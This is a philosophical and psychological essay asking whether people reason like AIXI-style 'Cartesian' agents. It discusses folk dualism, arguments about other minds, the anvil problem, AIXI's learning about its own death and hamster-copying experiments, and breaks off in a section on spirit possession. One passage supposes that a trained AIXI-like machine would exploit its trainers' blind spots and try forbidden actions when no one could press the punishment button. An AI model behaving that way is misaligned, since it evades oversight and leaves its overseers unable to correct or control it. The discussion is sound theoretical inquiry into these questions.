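# Whether humans are Cartesian reasoners: folk dualism, self-models and how people generalise to other minds

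## What it means to call a person a Cartesian reasoner

In the theory of artificial agents, a Cartesian reasoner models the world as if from outside it. It cannot form hypotheses about its own thinking, and it does not count itself as one of the agents it observes. The name comes from René Descartes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that mind and body are two different kinds of thing. Psychologists also use the name for the habit of thinking of mind and body this way, which some of them find in ordinary people. Whether people are Cartesian reasoners therefore depends a good deal on which meaning is intended.

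Suppose a woman at a party sees a stranger swallow a pill and faint. She is holding the same pill, and she puts it down. She has never taken it, but she applies evidence about someone else's body to her own without noticing the inference. A Cartesian reasoner could predict everything visible in the scene at least as well as she does, including how fast the stranger falls, when he will wake and which guest will faint next. It would still conclude nothing about what the pill would do to its own thinking, because it considers no possibility in which a pill changes its thinking. Rob Bensinger builds much of his case on this contrast in the essay *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), which criticises AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined and the usual model of a Cartesian reasoner. Bensinger argues that people watch others take drugs, suffer brain damage or die, and learn something about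 a class of minds that includes their own.

The woman's inference feels instant, but it has several steps, which Bensinger separates using the example of a hallucinogen he has never tried. He can study what the drug does to other physical systems, such as people or mice, and model how it works. He also has some beliefs, open to revision, about how his own brain states correspond to his experiences. These beliefs are called bridge hypotheses. Because he thinks he resembles other people, he applies his bridge hypotheses to their brains and guesses what they feel when they take the drug. He then uses that guess to predict what he would feel himself.

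The second reasoner's problem is its hypothesis class, the set of possible worlds to which it gives some probability. It can shift probability among those worlds as evidence comes in, but it can never learn that the real world is one outside the set, so neither more intelligence nor more data would help.

### Descartes and the sailor

Descartes' own position is substance dualism, the view that mind and body are two kinds of thing, each able to exist without the other. In the *Sixth Meditation* (1641), he argues that he has a clear and distinct idea of himself as a thing that thinks and takes up no space, and an equally clear idea of body as a thing that takes up space and does not think. God could bring about whatever Descartes clearly understands, so God could make one without the other. Descartes concludes that he is "really distinct" from his body and can exist without it.

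"Really distinct" is a technical phrase. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Descartes* explains, two substances are really distinct if each could exist without the other, whether or not they ever do. Descartes claimed to have shown only that the decay of the body does not entail the destruction of the mind. He also argued that a body can always be divided, whereas he finds no parts in his mind, and that his mind would lose nothing if he lost a foot or an arm. A stroke is a harder case for this argument, because brain damage can impair the mind. *René Descartes* notes that if minds need brains, then minds have parts after all, and that Descartes has not ruled this out.

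Descartes's contemporaries Pierre Gassendi and Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him how the mind could move the body, as when a decision raises an arm. They argued that one thing moves another by touching it, and a mind without extension has no surface to touch with. Descartes answered that the objection falsely assumes that two substances of different natures cannot act on each other. Few philosophers since have found this answer satisfying, but it shows that he never doubted that mind and body interact.

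Descartes denied that he was in his body as a sailor is in a ship. A sailor finds damage by looking, while a person whose body is hurt feels pain. Descartes called pain, hunger and thirst confused modes of thinking that arise from the mingling of mind and body. On his view, then, the body affects thought itself. The Cartesian agent of agent theory is a formal agent whose reasoning lies outside the world it models and which interacts with that world only through fixed inputs and outputs. It can learn of damage to itself only through those inputs, much as the sailor does by looking, so it differs from people as Descartes described them.

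### Three uses of one word

When psychologists and anthropologists ask whether people are "Cartesian", they mostly mean intuitive dualism, also called folk dualism, rather than the doctrine or the formal agent. Intuitive dualism is an untaught tendency to treat minds as distinct and separable from bodies, whatever the person says they believe. The psychologist Paul Bloom's claim that people are natural-born dualists is about this tendency.

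Scholars disagree about how closely this tendency matches Descartes's dualism. Paulo Sousa's *Are humans intuitive dualists?* (2008) opened a discussion of an article in which the philosopher Mitch Hodge argued that ordinary people are not Cartesian substance dualists. One of his reasons was that the folk position, as its proponents describe it, treats mind and soul as the same thing and the mind as the only source of a person's identity, and he found neither assumption in how people picture the dead. The anthropologist Emma Cohen replied that he had put more weight on the word "substance" than Bloom's work as a whole justified. Hodge answered that Bloom treats common-sense dualism and Cartesian dualism as the same, and asked what the common-sense kind could be if it was not Cartesian.

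Dan Sperber, another anthropologist, gave what looks like the right answer in a comment on Cognition and Culture's *We are not intuitive monists* (2013). He wrote that in his field "Cartesian dualism" describes a practice of treating causes as either physical or mental without reducing one to the other. Ordinary people don't need a complete and consistent inventory of what exists, and there is little reason to expect them to have one. On this reading, intuitive dualism appears in how people explain and predict things, and a person can have it in one conversation but not the next. It also need not divide a person into exactly two parts. Helen De Cruz, who wrote the post, described a Shinto account in which a person consists of one spirit, four souls and a body, and none of the four souls matches the Western idea of a mind.

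The agent-theoretic sense instead concerns the range of hypotheses a reasoner can consider. In the comments under his essay, Bensinger wrote that some agents can consider both states of the world that include them and states that do not, while a Cartesian agent's hypotheses are all about its own internal states and what might be causing them. The opposite is an embedded agent, one that is a physical part of the world it models and that the world can change.

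A person can be a Cartesian in one sense and not in another. Consider a churchgoer who believes that her soul will outlive her body. She also wears a helmet when she cycles, and before an operation she asks the surgeon whether the anaesthetic will affect her memory. She accepts dualism, or something near it, but she clearly thinks that a blow or a gas can alter her thinking. Bensinger mentions believers who go further and hold that partial brain damage impairs the mind while total damage sets it free. Those beliefs fit together oddly, but people who hold them can still conceive of death.

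The other is a neurologist who thinks that the mind is something the brain does. She watches a film in which a mother and daughter wake up in each other's bodies, and she follows the plot easily and always knows who is who. She rejects the doctrine, yet she reasons fluently as if minds could swap bodies. It is hard to say how much evidence that fluency provides, because people follow stories about time travel just as easily, and nobody infers that they have an untaught belief in it.

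### Other minds and the single case

The woman at the party assumed that the stranger had a mind. The traditional problem of other minds is to explain what justifies her assumption. Nobody sane doubts that other people have minds, as Philosophy Talk's *The Problem of Other Minds* notes, but it is difficult to justify the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* describes one source of the problem as an asymmetry. I usually know what I feel without inferring it, but I know what you feel only through your behaviour. Even telepathy would be "no better than the telephone" in this respect, as A. J. Ayer wrote, because any experience I had would be mine.

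John Stuart Mill gave the classic answer, the argument from analogy, in 1865. Other people have bodies like mine, and I know in my own case that a body is a precondition of feeling. They also behave in ways that feelings cause me to behave. So they probably have feelings too. Encyclopedia.com's *Other Minds* illustrates the argument with a toothache. When my tooth hurts, it is often decayed, and I groan and hold my jaw. So when I see someone else with a decayed tooth holding his jaw, I conclude that his tooth hurts.

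The best-known objection is that Mill generalises from one case, since each of us has observed the link between feeling and behaviour in only one person. John Dupré, whom Bryan Benham quotes as representative of the critics, remarked that an induction from one case to billions is "hardly deserving of the title 'argument.'" Ayer replied that each of us has observed the link many times and in many settings. This helps less than it seems to, because all those observations still come from one person.

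Alec Hyslop offered a better defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The argument should run from like causes to like effects. If physical states of my body cause my pain, then similar states of your body should cause pain in you. One well-understood case can be enough, provided that nature is uniform. Arguing from like effects to like causes is a mistake, because your groan might have a purely physical cause.

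Mill argues from my case to yours, but Hyslop's version relies on a principle about like causes, which works equally well in the other direction. If similar bodies respond similarly, the woman with the pill can learn about herself from the stranger. The worry about generalising from one case is also weaker here, since she may have seen forty people faint. But she has only observed their fainting, and her idea of how it feels still depends on her own experience alone.

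Some philosophers reject one's own case as the starting point. Norman Malcolm, following Wittgenstein, denied that anyone learns what a thought or feeling is from their own case. If he is right, we cannot reason by analogy from our own minds to others. Robert Pargetter thought that reference to oneself was unnecessary. On his view, we believe in other minds, as physicists believe in electrons, because they best explain what we observe. Andrew Melnyk replied that gross behaviour is too little evidence for that conclusion unless one adds what one knows from one's own case.

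These arguments are all about justification, but they also describe different ways people might understand other minds. Psychologists use the terms "mindreading" and "theory of mind" for explaining and predicting behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and goals. A person could do this by consulting her own mind or by applying a theory that makes no reference to her. Experiments can help settle which method people use, whatever philosophers conclude about whether it is justified.

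### Separability, self-placement and likeness

"Are people Cartesian?" covers at least three questions about them, and different observations bear on each.

The separability question is whether people think a mind could exist or move without its body. Someone probably thinks so if they say that a man whose brain has permanently stopped still misses his wife, or if they hear that two people's minds have been swapped and treat each person as now being in the other's body. Evidence against separability would include no longer ascribing any mental states once the brain stops, or insisting that each person stayed with their original body. Vaguer remarks are weak evidence either way. People often think of themselves as being "in here", somewhere behind the eyes, but as *So You Think You Exist. In Defense of Nolipsism* points out, that thought leaves open whether one is a brain or something quite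 different from the body.

The self-placement question is whether people represent their own body and thinking as things in the world that the world can alter or end. The answer can be different for the body and for thinking. A man who hands over his car keys before his first drink expects his judgment to be worse in three hours, and perhaps expects not to notice. He clearly treats his thinking as something alcohol can alter. His friend keeps his keys, confident that he will be able to judge later whether he is fit to drive. The friend knows that alcohol will slow his feet, but he treats his judgment as if alcohol couldn't affect it.

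Self-placement takes more than a self-model, which is whatever a system uses to represent and predict its own body, states or behaviour. Bensinger imagines giving a Cartesian agent a scanner that reports the state of its own circuits. The agent could predict the scanner's output perfectly and still assume that its memories will stay intact and determine its future choices. Caution is also poor evidence of self-placement. A trainer could teach such an agent to avoid a cliff edge by punishing it a little more with each step towards it, without the agent ever learning that a fall could destroy it. Better evidence comes from how a person responds to dangers that they have never met and that nobody has trained them to avoid, such as the stranger's pill.

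The likeness question is whether people treat themselves as one member of a class of similar minds, and infer both from themselves to others and from others to themselves. A cook who finds the soup too salty and expects her guests to agree is inferring from herself to others. If she then hears that nine of ten guests fell ill and expects to fall ill too, she is inferring from others to herself. Inferring in only one direction would count against a full yes, as with a smoker who accepts the figures for smokers but exempts himself. An exemption can be reasonable, though, when the people differ in a relevant way. The woman at the party might weigh twice as much as the stranger, so a fair test has to rule out such differences. Skill at mindreading does not settle the question, because someone could predict other people as an entomologist predicts ants, without counting herself among them.

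Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Descartes accepted separability but still held that the body alters thought. Someone might believe that every human being has the same kind of soul and that nothing physical can affect any of them. That person would answer yes to separability and likeness but no to self-placement, at least for thinking. A boxer may know from his concussions that a blow clouds his mind, yet believe he is unlike anyone else. A Cartesian agent needs no view about whether minds can leave bodies, because none of its hypotheses place its own thinking in a body. So a survey in which nearly everyone professed belief in a soul would not show whether people are Cartesian in the sense used in agent theory.

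The woman's inference about the pill needs two of the three. She has to put herself in the same class as the stranger, and she has to be able to suppose that a pill could change her own thinking. If she lacks either one, she has no reason to put the pill down, however well she predicts everyone else in the room.

Every person is a bounded reasoner, with limited memory, time and data. Nobody has a complete model of their own brain, and Bensinger admits that his grasp of how his brain states relate to his experiences is weak. Someone who fails to foresee what a drug will do to them may therefore be able to consider the possibility but not know enough yet to predict it. A reader of the essay objected that his small children would have come to serious harm long ago without their parents watching them. Bensinger accepted the point and replied that what matters is whether the reasoner ever grows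 up. The way to distinguish ignorance from a gap in the hypothesis class is to give the person more evidence and see whether they learn.

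## AIXI as the model of a Cartesian reasoner

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that could learn to do well in any environment a computer program can describe. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) summarises it as a Bayesian agent. AIXI starts with a probability for every such environment, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out the calculation. It is still useful for thinking about people, because its definition is exact enough to show where the formula leaves the agent's own thinking out of the world.

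### From Solomonoff's prior to a choice of action

AIXI's starting probabilities come from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which predicts how a sequence of symbols will continue. Solomonoff treated each possible explanation of a sequence as a computer program that prints it, and gave a program L bits long a weight of $2^{-L}$. A 10-bit program weighs 1/1,024, and an 11-bit program weighs half that. Shorter programs are simpler explanations, so the rule is a precise version of the advice to prefer the simpler theory. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, and halving the weight offsets this. No program may be the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the total weight at or below one.

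Solomonoff induction starts with infinitely many programs and learns by discarding those whose output doesn't match the sequence observed so far. Suppose, for simplicity, that the sequence is 010101 and only two programs have printed it correctly. The first alternates 0 and 1 forever and is 10 bits long. The second alternates for six symbols and then prints only 1s, and the extra instruction makes it 17 bits long. Because the first program is 7 bits shorter, it has $2^7$, or 128, times the weight of the second, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 128/129, about 99 percent. If the next symbol is 1 instead, the first program is discarded and the second has all the probability.

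Program lengths depend on the universal machine, the abstract computer that runs the programs, much as a sentence is longer in some languages than in others. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that changing the machine changes the number of prediction errors only by a constant, so a poor choice of machine stops mattering with enough data.

Hutter turned this predictor into an agent. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. A hypothesis is now a program that reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards.

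An agent has two levers and ten pulls, and it is considering two programs that could describe how the levers work. The first is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for each pull of the left lever and nothing for the right. The second is 12 bits long and does the reverse. The first program gets four times the weight because it is two bits shorter, so the agent gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A single pull of either lever shows which program is correct, and the agent can use that knowledge for the other nine pulls. If it starts with the left lever, its total reward is 10 if the first program is correct and 9 if the second is, for an average of 9.8. Starting with the right lever averages 9.2. The agent therefore pulls the left lever first, and if it gets no reward, it pulls the right lever for the remaining nine.

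AIXI makes the same comparison over all programs. In cycle k it takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-L(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is the universal machine, q is a program and L(q) is its length in bits. Cycle k is the present, and m is the last cycle the agent plans for. The last sum runs over every program that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, prints exactly the observations $o_1$ to $o_m$ and the rewards $r_1$ to $r_m$. The observations and rewards before cycle k have already occurred, so programs that don't reproduce them contribute nothing. Those from k to m make up a possible future, and the sum gives its weight. The square brackets hold the total reward in that future. The other sums run over everything the environment might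 return, and each "max" picks the agent's best action at that point. The "arg max" at the front returns the action itself rather than its value.

### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

No amount of evidence can lead AIXI to the hypothesis that its world contains AIXI, because every hypothesis it considers is a program and no program computes what AIXI does. Suppose someone wrote a program that made Solomonoff's predictions. A second program could run the first at every step and print whichever symbol the first gave the lower probability. The first program would then predict badly forever on a sequence that a program had produced. But Solomonoff's method makes only a limited total error on any such sequence, so the first program cannot exist. AIXI depends on the same predictions, so no program can compute it either.

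Hutter also defined AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle. Like AIXI, it is not among its own hypotheses, because it needs roughly $t \times 2^l$ steps per cycle, which exceeds the limit of t. With l at 1,000, that is more than $10^{300}$ steps.

A reasoner is not Cartesian just because it is too large to model itself, though. Bensinger asked three AIXI specialists, whom he does not name, to comment on his argument. One pointed out that people cannot grasp every detail of their own minds either, and suspected that no agent could. Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI in Bensinger's essay, which is a dialogue, adds that a brain can think about a galaxy without being as complex as one. A man needs only the rough idea that alcohol can affect his judgment in order to hand over his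 car keys before drinking.

AIXI cannot represent even the rough idea. Each program takes AIXI's actions as inputs, and the chain of maximisations outside the programs determines those actions. A program can make anything happen after AIXI acts, but it cannot make AIXI choose badly five cycles from now, because the formula assumes that AIXI will choose the best action then. The scanner that Bensinger imagines attaching to such an agent's circuits would not help, because AIXI would treat its readings only as more observations to predict.

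Connecting AIXItl's output to its own source code, so that its actions could change the code, doesn't solve the problem either. *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* considers this setup and concludes that the result would no longer be AIXItl. A commenter replied that it would be AIXItl for at least the first step. He expected it to perform very poorly after that, because it would start without a good model of self-modification and would probably replace itself with something useless.

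AIXI also lacks the revisable bridge hypotheses that Bensinger relies on when he thinks about an untried drug. Instead it has a single fixed rule, which he calls a bridge axiom, that observing a symbol is the same as the environment program printing it. A patient who wakes after an operation might see that the clock has jumped from nine to eleven. Someone may have moved the hands, or the gas may have switched off her experience for two hours. The second explanation is a bridge hypothesis, and she can check it by watching another patient go under. AIXI could learn to predict the jump, perhaps with a program that contains two unreported hours, but no program could represent AIXI's own reasoning as having stopped.

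One reader of the essay doubted that bridge hypotheses add anything. The reader argued that if AIXI saw a room upside down through a magnifying glass, it could work out that the glass had flipped the image, and that a retina should be no different from a pair of reading glasses. The objection seems right about input, since a program can contain any rule about how the world reaches the camera. But a drug can also change what happens to the picture after it arrives, and the choice that follows, and AIXI's programs don't describe either.

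### The anvil

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose arguments Bensinger develops, illustrated the danger with a machine that reasons like AIXI and uses a robot arm to hold an anvil over the computer it runs on. Bensinger thinks that what the machine predicts will depend on its past. If it has only ever seen a laboratory, it will probably predict that it will keep seeing one. If it has learned that grit on its lens blurs the picture, it might predict that smashing the camera will give it a clearer view.

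Xia proposes allowing programs that halt, so that the machine can consider the possibility that its experience ends. Bensinger answers that such programs would have too little weight to matter, because halting takes extra code. Suppose the shortest program that has predicted everything correctly so far keeps printing observations after the anvil lands, while another does the same until the impact and then stops, which takes 20 extra bits of code. The odds against the second program are then $2^{20}$ to 1, or about a million to one. The two programs make the same predictions until the impact, so no earlier observation can change those odds.

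At those odds, the risk of death hardly affects the decision. If the machine would lose 1,000 units of future reward by dying, its expected loss is about 0.001 units, so it would drop the anvil for a reward of 0.01.

The figure of 20 bits is an assumption, and a different universal machine might make it 5. The odds would then be 32 to 1, the expected loss would be about 30 units, and the agent would keep the anvil well away from itself. In ordinary prediction, the choice of universal machine stops mattering once there is enough data. Here no data arrive that could correct for it, so the agent's caution always depends on an arbitrary choice.

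It is also uncertain whether an ending takes extra code. One reader argued that carrying on is what takes extra code, because a program that simulates physics already determines what happens to a smashed computer and would need more bits to single out that matter and continue the observations regardless. Another reader replied that every program to which AIXI gives significant weight must already single out that matter, since it has to print what reaches that particular camera. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that Bensinger is right. Each program needs a rule for turning physical states into printed observations, and all the evidence about that rule comes from times when the camera was whole. Once the camera is gone, the shortest rule might print zeros, print garbage or stop, and neither reader proved which.

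The specialist who compared AIXI's self-knowledge with ours argues that AIXI doesn't need to represent its own end. It could instead predict a permanently black picture with the worst possible reward, a possibility it does consider. Xia makes a similar point with the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, which a good predictor might expect to reach 0 and stay there. Bensinger replies that an agent walking up to a cliff experiences nothing like a countdown, and that every dark spell in its past has ended. He compares this to your toaster repeatedly burning and cutting you in unlikely ways one morning. You would become wary of the toaster, but you wouldn't conclude that the universe would cease to exist if you used it again.

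Xia also argues that AIXI can think anything a more realistic reasoner can. That reasoner would presumably be a program, so it is among AIXI's hypotheses, and AIXI could follow its advice. Bensinger replies that AIXI weights a program only by how short it is and whether it predicts observations correctly. He claims that for every program that reasons sensibly about its own destruction, a simpler one fits the observations so far equally well but then predicts something unrealistic, so AIXI has no reason to prefer the sensible program's advice.

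Trainers might also use small punishments, as with the cliff edge, and trust the machine to generalise from eight deadly things to a ninth. Bensinger doubts this would last. The machine would be learning what its trainers consider deadly, so it would ignore any danger it expected them to miss. It might accept a small punishment to check for a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. And if it noticed that punishments come from a hand on a button, it would have a reason to try the cliff when nobody was there to press it.

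The specialist's simplest defence of AIXI was that any learner, human or not, may not know that an anvil is dangerous until it has tried one. That would be true of a child who grew up alone on an island, but most people learn of the danger from what happened to somebody else.

### Death as missing probability

Bensinger's claim that death lies outside AIXI's hypothesis class is too strong. Some programs stop printing but never halt, and no general method can identify and exclude them all, so the probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. If AIXI assigns 0.6 to seeing a light and 0.3 to seeing darkness, the missing 0.1 is the probability of receiving nothing at all. An agent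 that receives nothing can take no further action, because it is only a rule for turning past observations into actions.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that when an agent's probabilities for what it will observe next add up to less than one, a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if the missing probability led to death, a permanent state with a reward of zero. Nobody has to program in the idea of death. When rewards run from 0 to 1, nothing is worse than death, and an agent that knows its environment will avoid actions that are certain to kill it. If someone subtracts a constant so that every reward is negative, the same agent will choose a fatal action whenever it has one. If the probabilities added up to one, subtracting a constant would not change its behaviour.

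But AIXI has to learn about its environment, and experience misleads it about its own mortality. Martin and colleagues compare a risky world with a safe one that is identical except that the agent always survives. They prove that the odds AIXI gives the risky world over the safe one never rise, and that they fall whenever the agent survives a risk. If each cycle carries a 10 percent chance of death, surviving twenty cycles multiplies the odds by $0.9^{20}$, about 0.12, and surviving fifty multiplies them by about 0.005. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky world, and the agent can't learn from its own death. As long as it survives, its estimate of the chance of dying on its present course approaches zero, however dangerous the world is.

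AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying can stay high for actions it has never tried. Suppose jumping off a cliff is certain death and standing still is safe. If AIXI always stands still, it gets no evidence about jumping, so it keeps the probability it first gave to dying from a jump. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that no action could kill it.

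AIXI can represent death but cannot learn the truth about it from its own survival. This makes the 20-bit example slightly worse, because if the fatal hypothesis also implied some earlier risk, each survival has already counted against it. A roofer can make the same mistake and grow more confident in his footing each year he doesn't fall, but he can also learn about the risk from other roofers' deaths.

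### One mind among many

The roofer can learn something from the funeral because he thinks his own body and brain are like the dead man's. Bensinger writes that he thinks of himself as "one mind among many", and that AIXI cannot do this. AIXI can model other people's brains in any detail and predict what a stroke will do to a patient's speech. But those brains are inside the programs and its own reasoning is not, so it cannot compare them. Bensinger claims that if two physically identical AIXI-type machines met, neither could directly infer anything about its own computations from the other's.

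A reader asked why twin AIXItl machines couldn't at least recognise each other in a mirror. Someone answered that destroying one twin would not stop the other's stream of observations, so the survivor would only have one more thing to observe. A complete AIXItl is also too large to be one of its twin's hypotheses. The reader then suggested putting several AIXItl machines in a room with cameras and mirrors, and letting each read the others' observations and rewards. After some years, the simplest program that accounts for all the data might produce every machine's stream in the same way. If an anvil were then dropped on one machine, the others would read garbage from it and, on this proposal, avoid anvils from then on.

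This version is stronger than the earlier reply allows. A program that covers all the machines needn't contain a complete copy of any of them. It could contain only a rule that an anvil landing on this kind of casing turns the readings into garbage, and that rule could also cover the surviving machine's own readings. Another reader made a similar argument about a single AIXI running on machines in several cities. When someone smashes the New York machine, the agent's input from New York goes black, and the agent can work out what would happen if it lost every machine.

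AIXI might therefore learn what an anvil would do to its own camera and arm by observing what one did to another machine. But it could not learn that an anvil might change how it makes decisions. If the anvil had only dented the other machine, so that it kept working but made worse decisions, the undamaged machines could predict its mistakes but would still plan as if a dent could never cause such mistakes in themselves.

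A reader suggested to Bensinger that AIXI would discover the computer it runs on by noticing a large machine whose outputs always matched its own, and would learn to protect and improve it. Bensinger agreed that it might, but thought AIXI would treat the computer as a useful tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. People experiment more carefully on something they think is themselves than on a tool.

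The reader who proposed the room of machines also remarked that many humans believe themselves to be Cartesian and still generalise from other people without much trouble. Someone replied that AIXI's structure leaves it unable to believe anything else about itself, which may not be true of humans. The churchgoer who asks her surgeon about the anaesthetic believes in a soul, but that belief doesn't limit the possibilities she can consider.

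### Hutter's reply

Hutter does not expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. According to a commenter on Bensinger's essay who had discussed the problem with Hutter, he thinks an agent will form a self-model by watching its own actions through its camera, just as you see your hand moving when you write. On this view, the agent will learn about all of its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions. That exception is large because it includes the part that does the thinking.

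Cole Wyeth, who researches AIXI, reports a broader argument from his conversations with Hutter. The argument is that humans historically believed in a soul and mostly got along fine, so Cartesian dualism does people no practical harm, and there is no reason to expect it to make AIXI drop an anvil on its head. One objection is that pain keeps humans from damaging their bodies, whatever they believe about souls. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, so pain probably provides much of this protection.

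The historical argument also conflates belief in a soul with AIXI's kind of dualism. Believers in souls knew that drink or fever could cloud their thinking. Their history is good evidence that someone can believe in a soul and live safely, but it is very little evidence of how a person would manage if she could not conceive of a fever affecting her thoughts, because such a person may never have existed. Wyeth himself accepts that the standard definition of AIXI may fail the anvil test, and has proposed a repair.

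Other defenders thought humans were no better off. One reader of Bensinger's essay argued that people grasp death no more deeply than AIXI does, since small children misjudge dangers and many adults expect an afterlife. Bensinger replied that if adults understood death no better than AIXI, they would routinely drop real anvils on their heads. Another reader added that religious people put much effort and money into staying alive, far more than a religious ban on suicide requires. Adults clearly act on the danger of death, but this alone doesn't show why, since pain, habit and upbringing could produce much of the same caution in someone who reasoned like AIXI.

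### What an AIXI-like person would do

A woman who reasoned as AIXI does, but with ordinary limits on memory and time, would answer the separability question differently for herself and for other people. Other people are part of the world she models. Once her neighbour's brain stopped, he would no longer talk, walk or react, and the idea that he still missed his wife would add nothing to her predictions. But she would expect her own experiences to continue after any event, apart from the small probability she gave at the start to their ending, and she wouldn't need a theory of souls to expect this.

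Intuitive dualism predicts instead that people will treat other people's minds as outlasting their bodies too. People who ascribe thoughts to a dead stranger may be intuitive dualists, but they are not reasoning as this woman does. A study with questions only about strangers could miss her, because she would look like a strict materialist.

She would answer the self-placement question yes for her body and no for her thinking. She would learn that wet floors make her fall and that wine makes her clumsy, and she might refuse to drive after drinking. The specialist's comments explain that if someone tampers with AIXI's chip so that choosing one action has the effect of another, AIXI can treat this as a fact about its environment. It would record that it chose to stretch its left arm and that the right arm moved. Similarly, the woman would say that the steering wheel stops responding to her when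 she has been drinking.

A decision in which clumsiness plays no part is a fairer test. A man might delete his ex-girlfriend's number before a party because he expects to make a bad choice at midnight and accepts some inconvenience to prevent it. The AIXI-like woman would see no point in this, because the formula has a "max" at each future step, so she plans as if she will choose well when the time comes. She would still plan this way after sending twenty embarrassing messages.

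On the likeness question, she would learn about her body from other people, but not about her mind. If nine guests got a rash after eating the soup, she could predict a rash on her own arm, because she can observe her arm. If the soup left nine guests confused, she could predict how the tenth would talk. She might predict that her own speech would slur, but she would still expect to think clearly.

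She also wouldn't start out treating her own feelings as a guide to other people's. If the soup tasted too salty to her, she would not take this as a sign that her guests disliked it, as someone who assumed others were like her might. She would first have to observe that her own taste predicted the looks on their faces, and only then would she use it, as she would a thermometer.

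## Experiments with duplicated bodies and exchanged minds

Psychologists have tried to find out whether people think the mind is separable from the body by telling them stories and asking questions about them. In some stories, a machine copies a body, and the experimenters ask whether the copy has the original's memories. In others, a mind leaves its body, and they ask which traits go with it.

Someone who thinks the mind is something the body does should expect an exact copy of a body to have all the original's memories, skills and fears. If a participant says the copy would have the original's limp but not its fears, she seems to think fears are not part of the body that the machine copied. The stories about a mind leaving its body test what people think remains without the body. Someone who thinks memory belongs to the mind and hunger to the body should expect a person without a body to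 remember lunch but not to want it.

### Copying the body

The psychologist Bruce Hood wrote in HuffPost that young children are not good at thought experiments, so he and his colleagues staged one. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012) showed five- and six-year-olds a machine with flashing lights and buzzers that seemed to copy anything put inside it. The children met a live hamster and learned that he had a blue heart, a broken tooth and a marble in his stomach. They then gave him new memories by showing him a picture, whispering their names in his ear and tickling him. A hidden experimenter helped the machine produce a second hamster that looked just like him.

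Scientific American reported that most of the children thought the new hamster had the first one's physical traits, such as a blue heart and a marble in its stomach. When the first hamster had no name, about half thought the new one did not share its memories. When the experimenters introduced the first hamster as Dax, about 70 percent thought so. The children could not see a blue heart or a marble in a stomach, so they were probably not just accepting the traits they could check.

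Forstmann and Burgmer (2015), in *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, adapted the trick as a written story for adults. In the story, future scientists scan a lab hamster called Jimmy atom by atom and build a copy called Bert from basic chemicals. The copy is explicitly described as 100 percent identical, and the machine as never failing. Participants learned six physical facts about Jimmy, including that he had a limp, a scar and the flu, and six mental ones, including that he feared a cruel lab intern and vividly remembered his sister. They then rated how far each fact was true of each hamster, from 1 ("definitely no") through 4 ("undecided") to 7 ("definitely yes"). Later versions changed the animal, the names or the machine. The average ratings for what came out of the machine were as follows.

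| What came out of the machine | People | Physical traits | Mental traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a hamster, both animals named | 98 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Copy of a hamster, no names | 58 | 5.63 | 4.45 |
| Copy of a human scientist | 67 | 6.26 | 4.92 |
| Copy of a robot | 55 | 5.93 | 5.94 |
| Hamster rebuilt from new molecules, original destroyed | 83 | 6.15 | 5.30 |
| Hamster taken apart and rebuilt from its own molecules | 67 | 6.47 | 6.10 |

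Every copy of a living thing scored lower on mental traits than on physical ones, while the robot did not. But few of these scores look like those a convinced dualist would give. On average, people were undecided about whether Bert had Jimmy's mental traits, and they leaned towards thinking that the copied scientist had the original's.

The effect was fairly small in the human case, which matters most for the separability question. Participants also rated the original scientist lower on mental traits (5.98) than on physical ones (6.74), as if going through the machine had altered his mind. Forstmann and Burgmer suggest that this is because he would have understood what was happening and reacted to it. The fair measure is therefore how much further the copy fell below the original on mental traits than on physical ones. This difference was 0.57 points for the scientist, 1.08 for the nameless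 hamster and 1.92 for the named hamster. Forstmann and Burgmer rightly conclude that names don't explain the effect, since it also appeared without them. Their figures still suggest that names enlarge it, as they did for the children, although no single experiment compared the named and nameless hamsters.

They went back to the hamster for the remaining studies, partly because ideas about immortal souls might influence people's answers about a human. In one study, 73 adults rated the hamsters while remembering a string of characters. The gap between Bert's physical and mental traits was 0.90 points for people given "1234567" and 1.77 for those given "n63#m1Q". In two studies of German students, the gap was also larger among those who had just written about a time when their intuition served them well than among those who had written about careful reasoning (3.46 against 1.99, and 3.39 against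 2.50).

Forstmann and Burgmer take this as a sign that dualism is the default and that people need effort to correct it. But to answer that all of Bert's memories were copied, a participant has to recall that memories depend on the brain and that the machine copied the brain, then infer that the copy is complete. A reasoner with limited capacity who is also remembering a password may not finish that inference. She would then give the same answers as an intuitive dualist, whether or not she already thought of the mind as separable.

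### Moving the mind

Stories in which a mind enters another body are common outside laboratories. In 2008, the anthropologist Emma Cohen and the psychologist Justin Barrett described one widespread form, spirit possession, as a case in which people readily think of persons and bodies as separable. But possession beliefs alone are weak evidence that people tend to think this way without being taught, because they can learn these beliefs from their neighbours.

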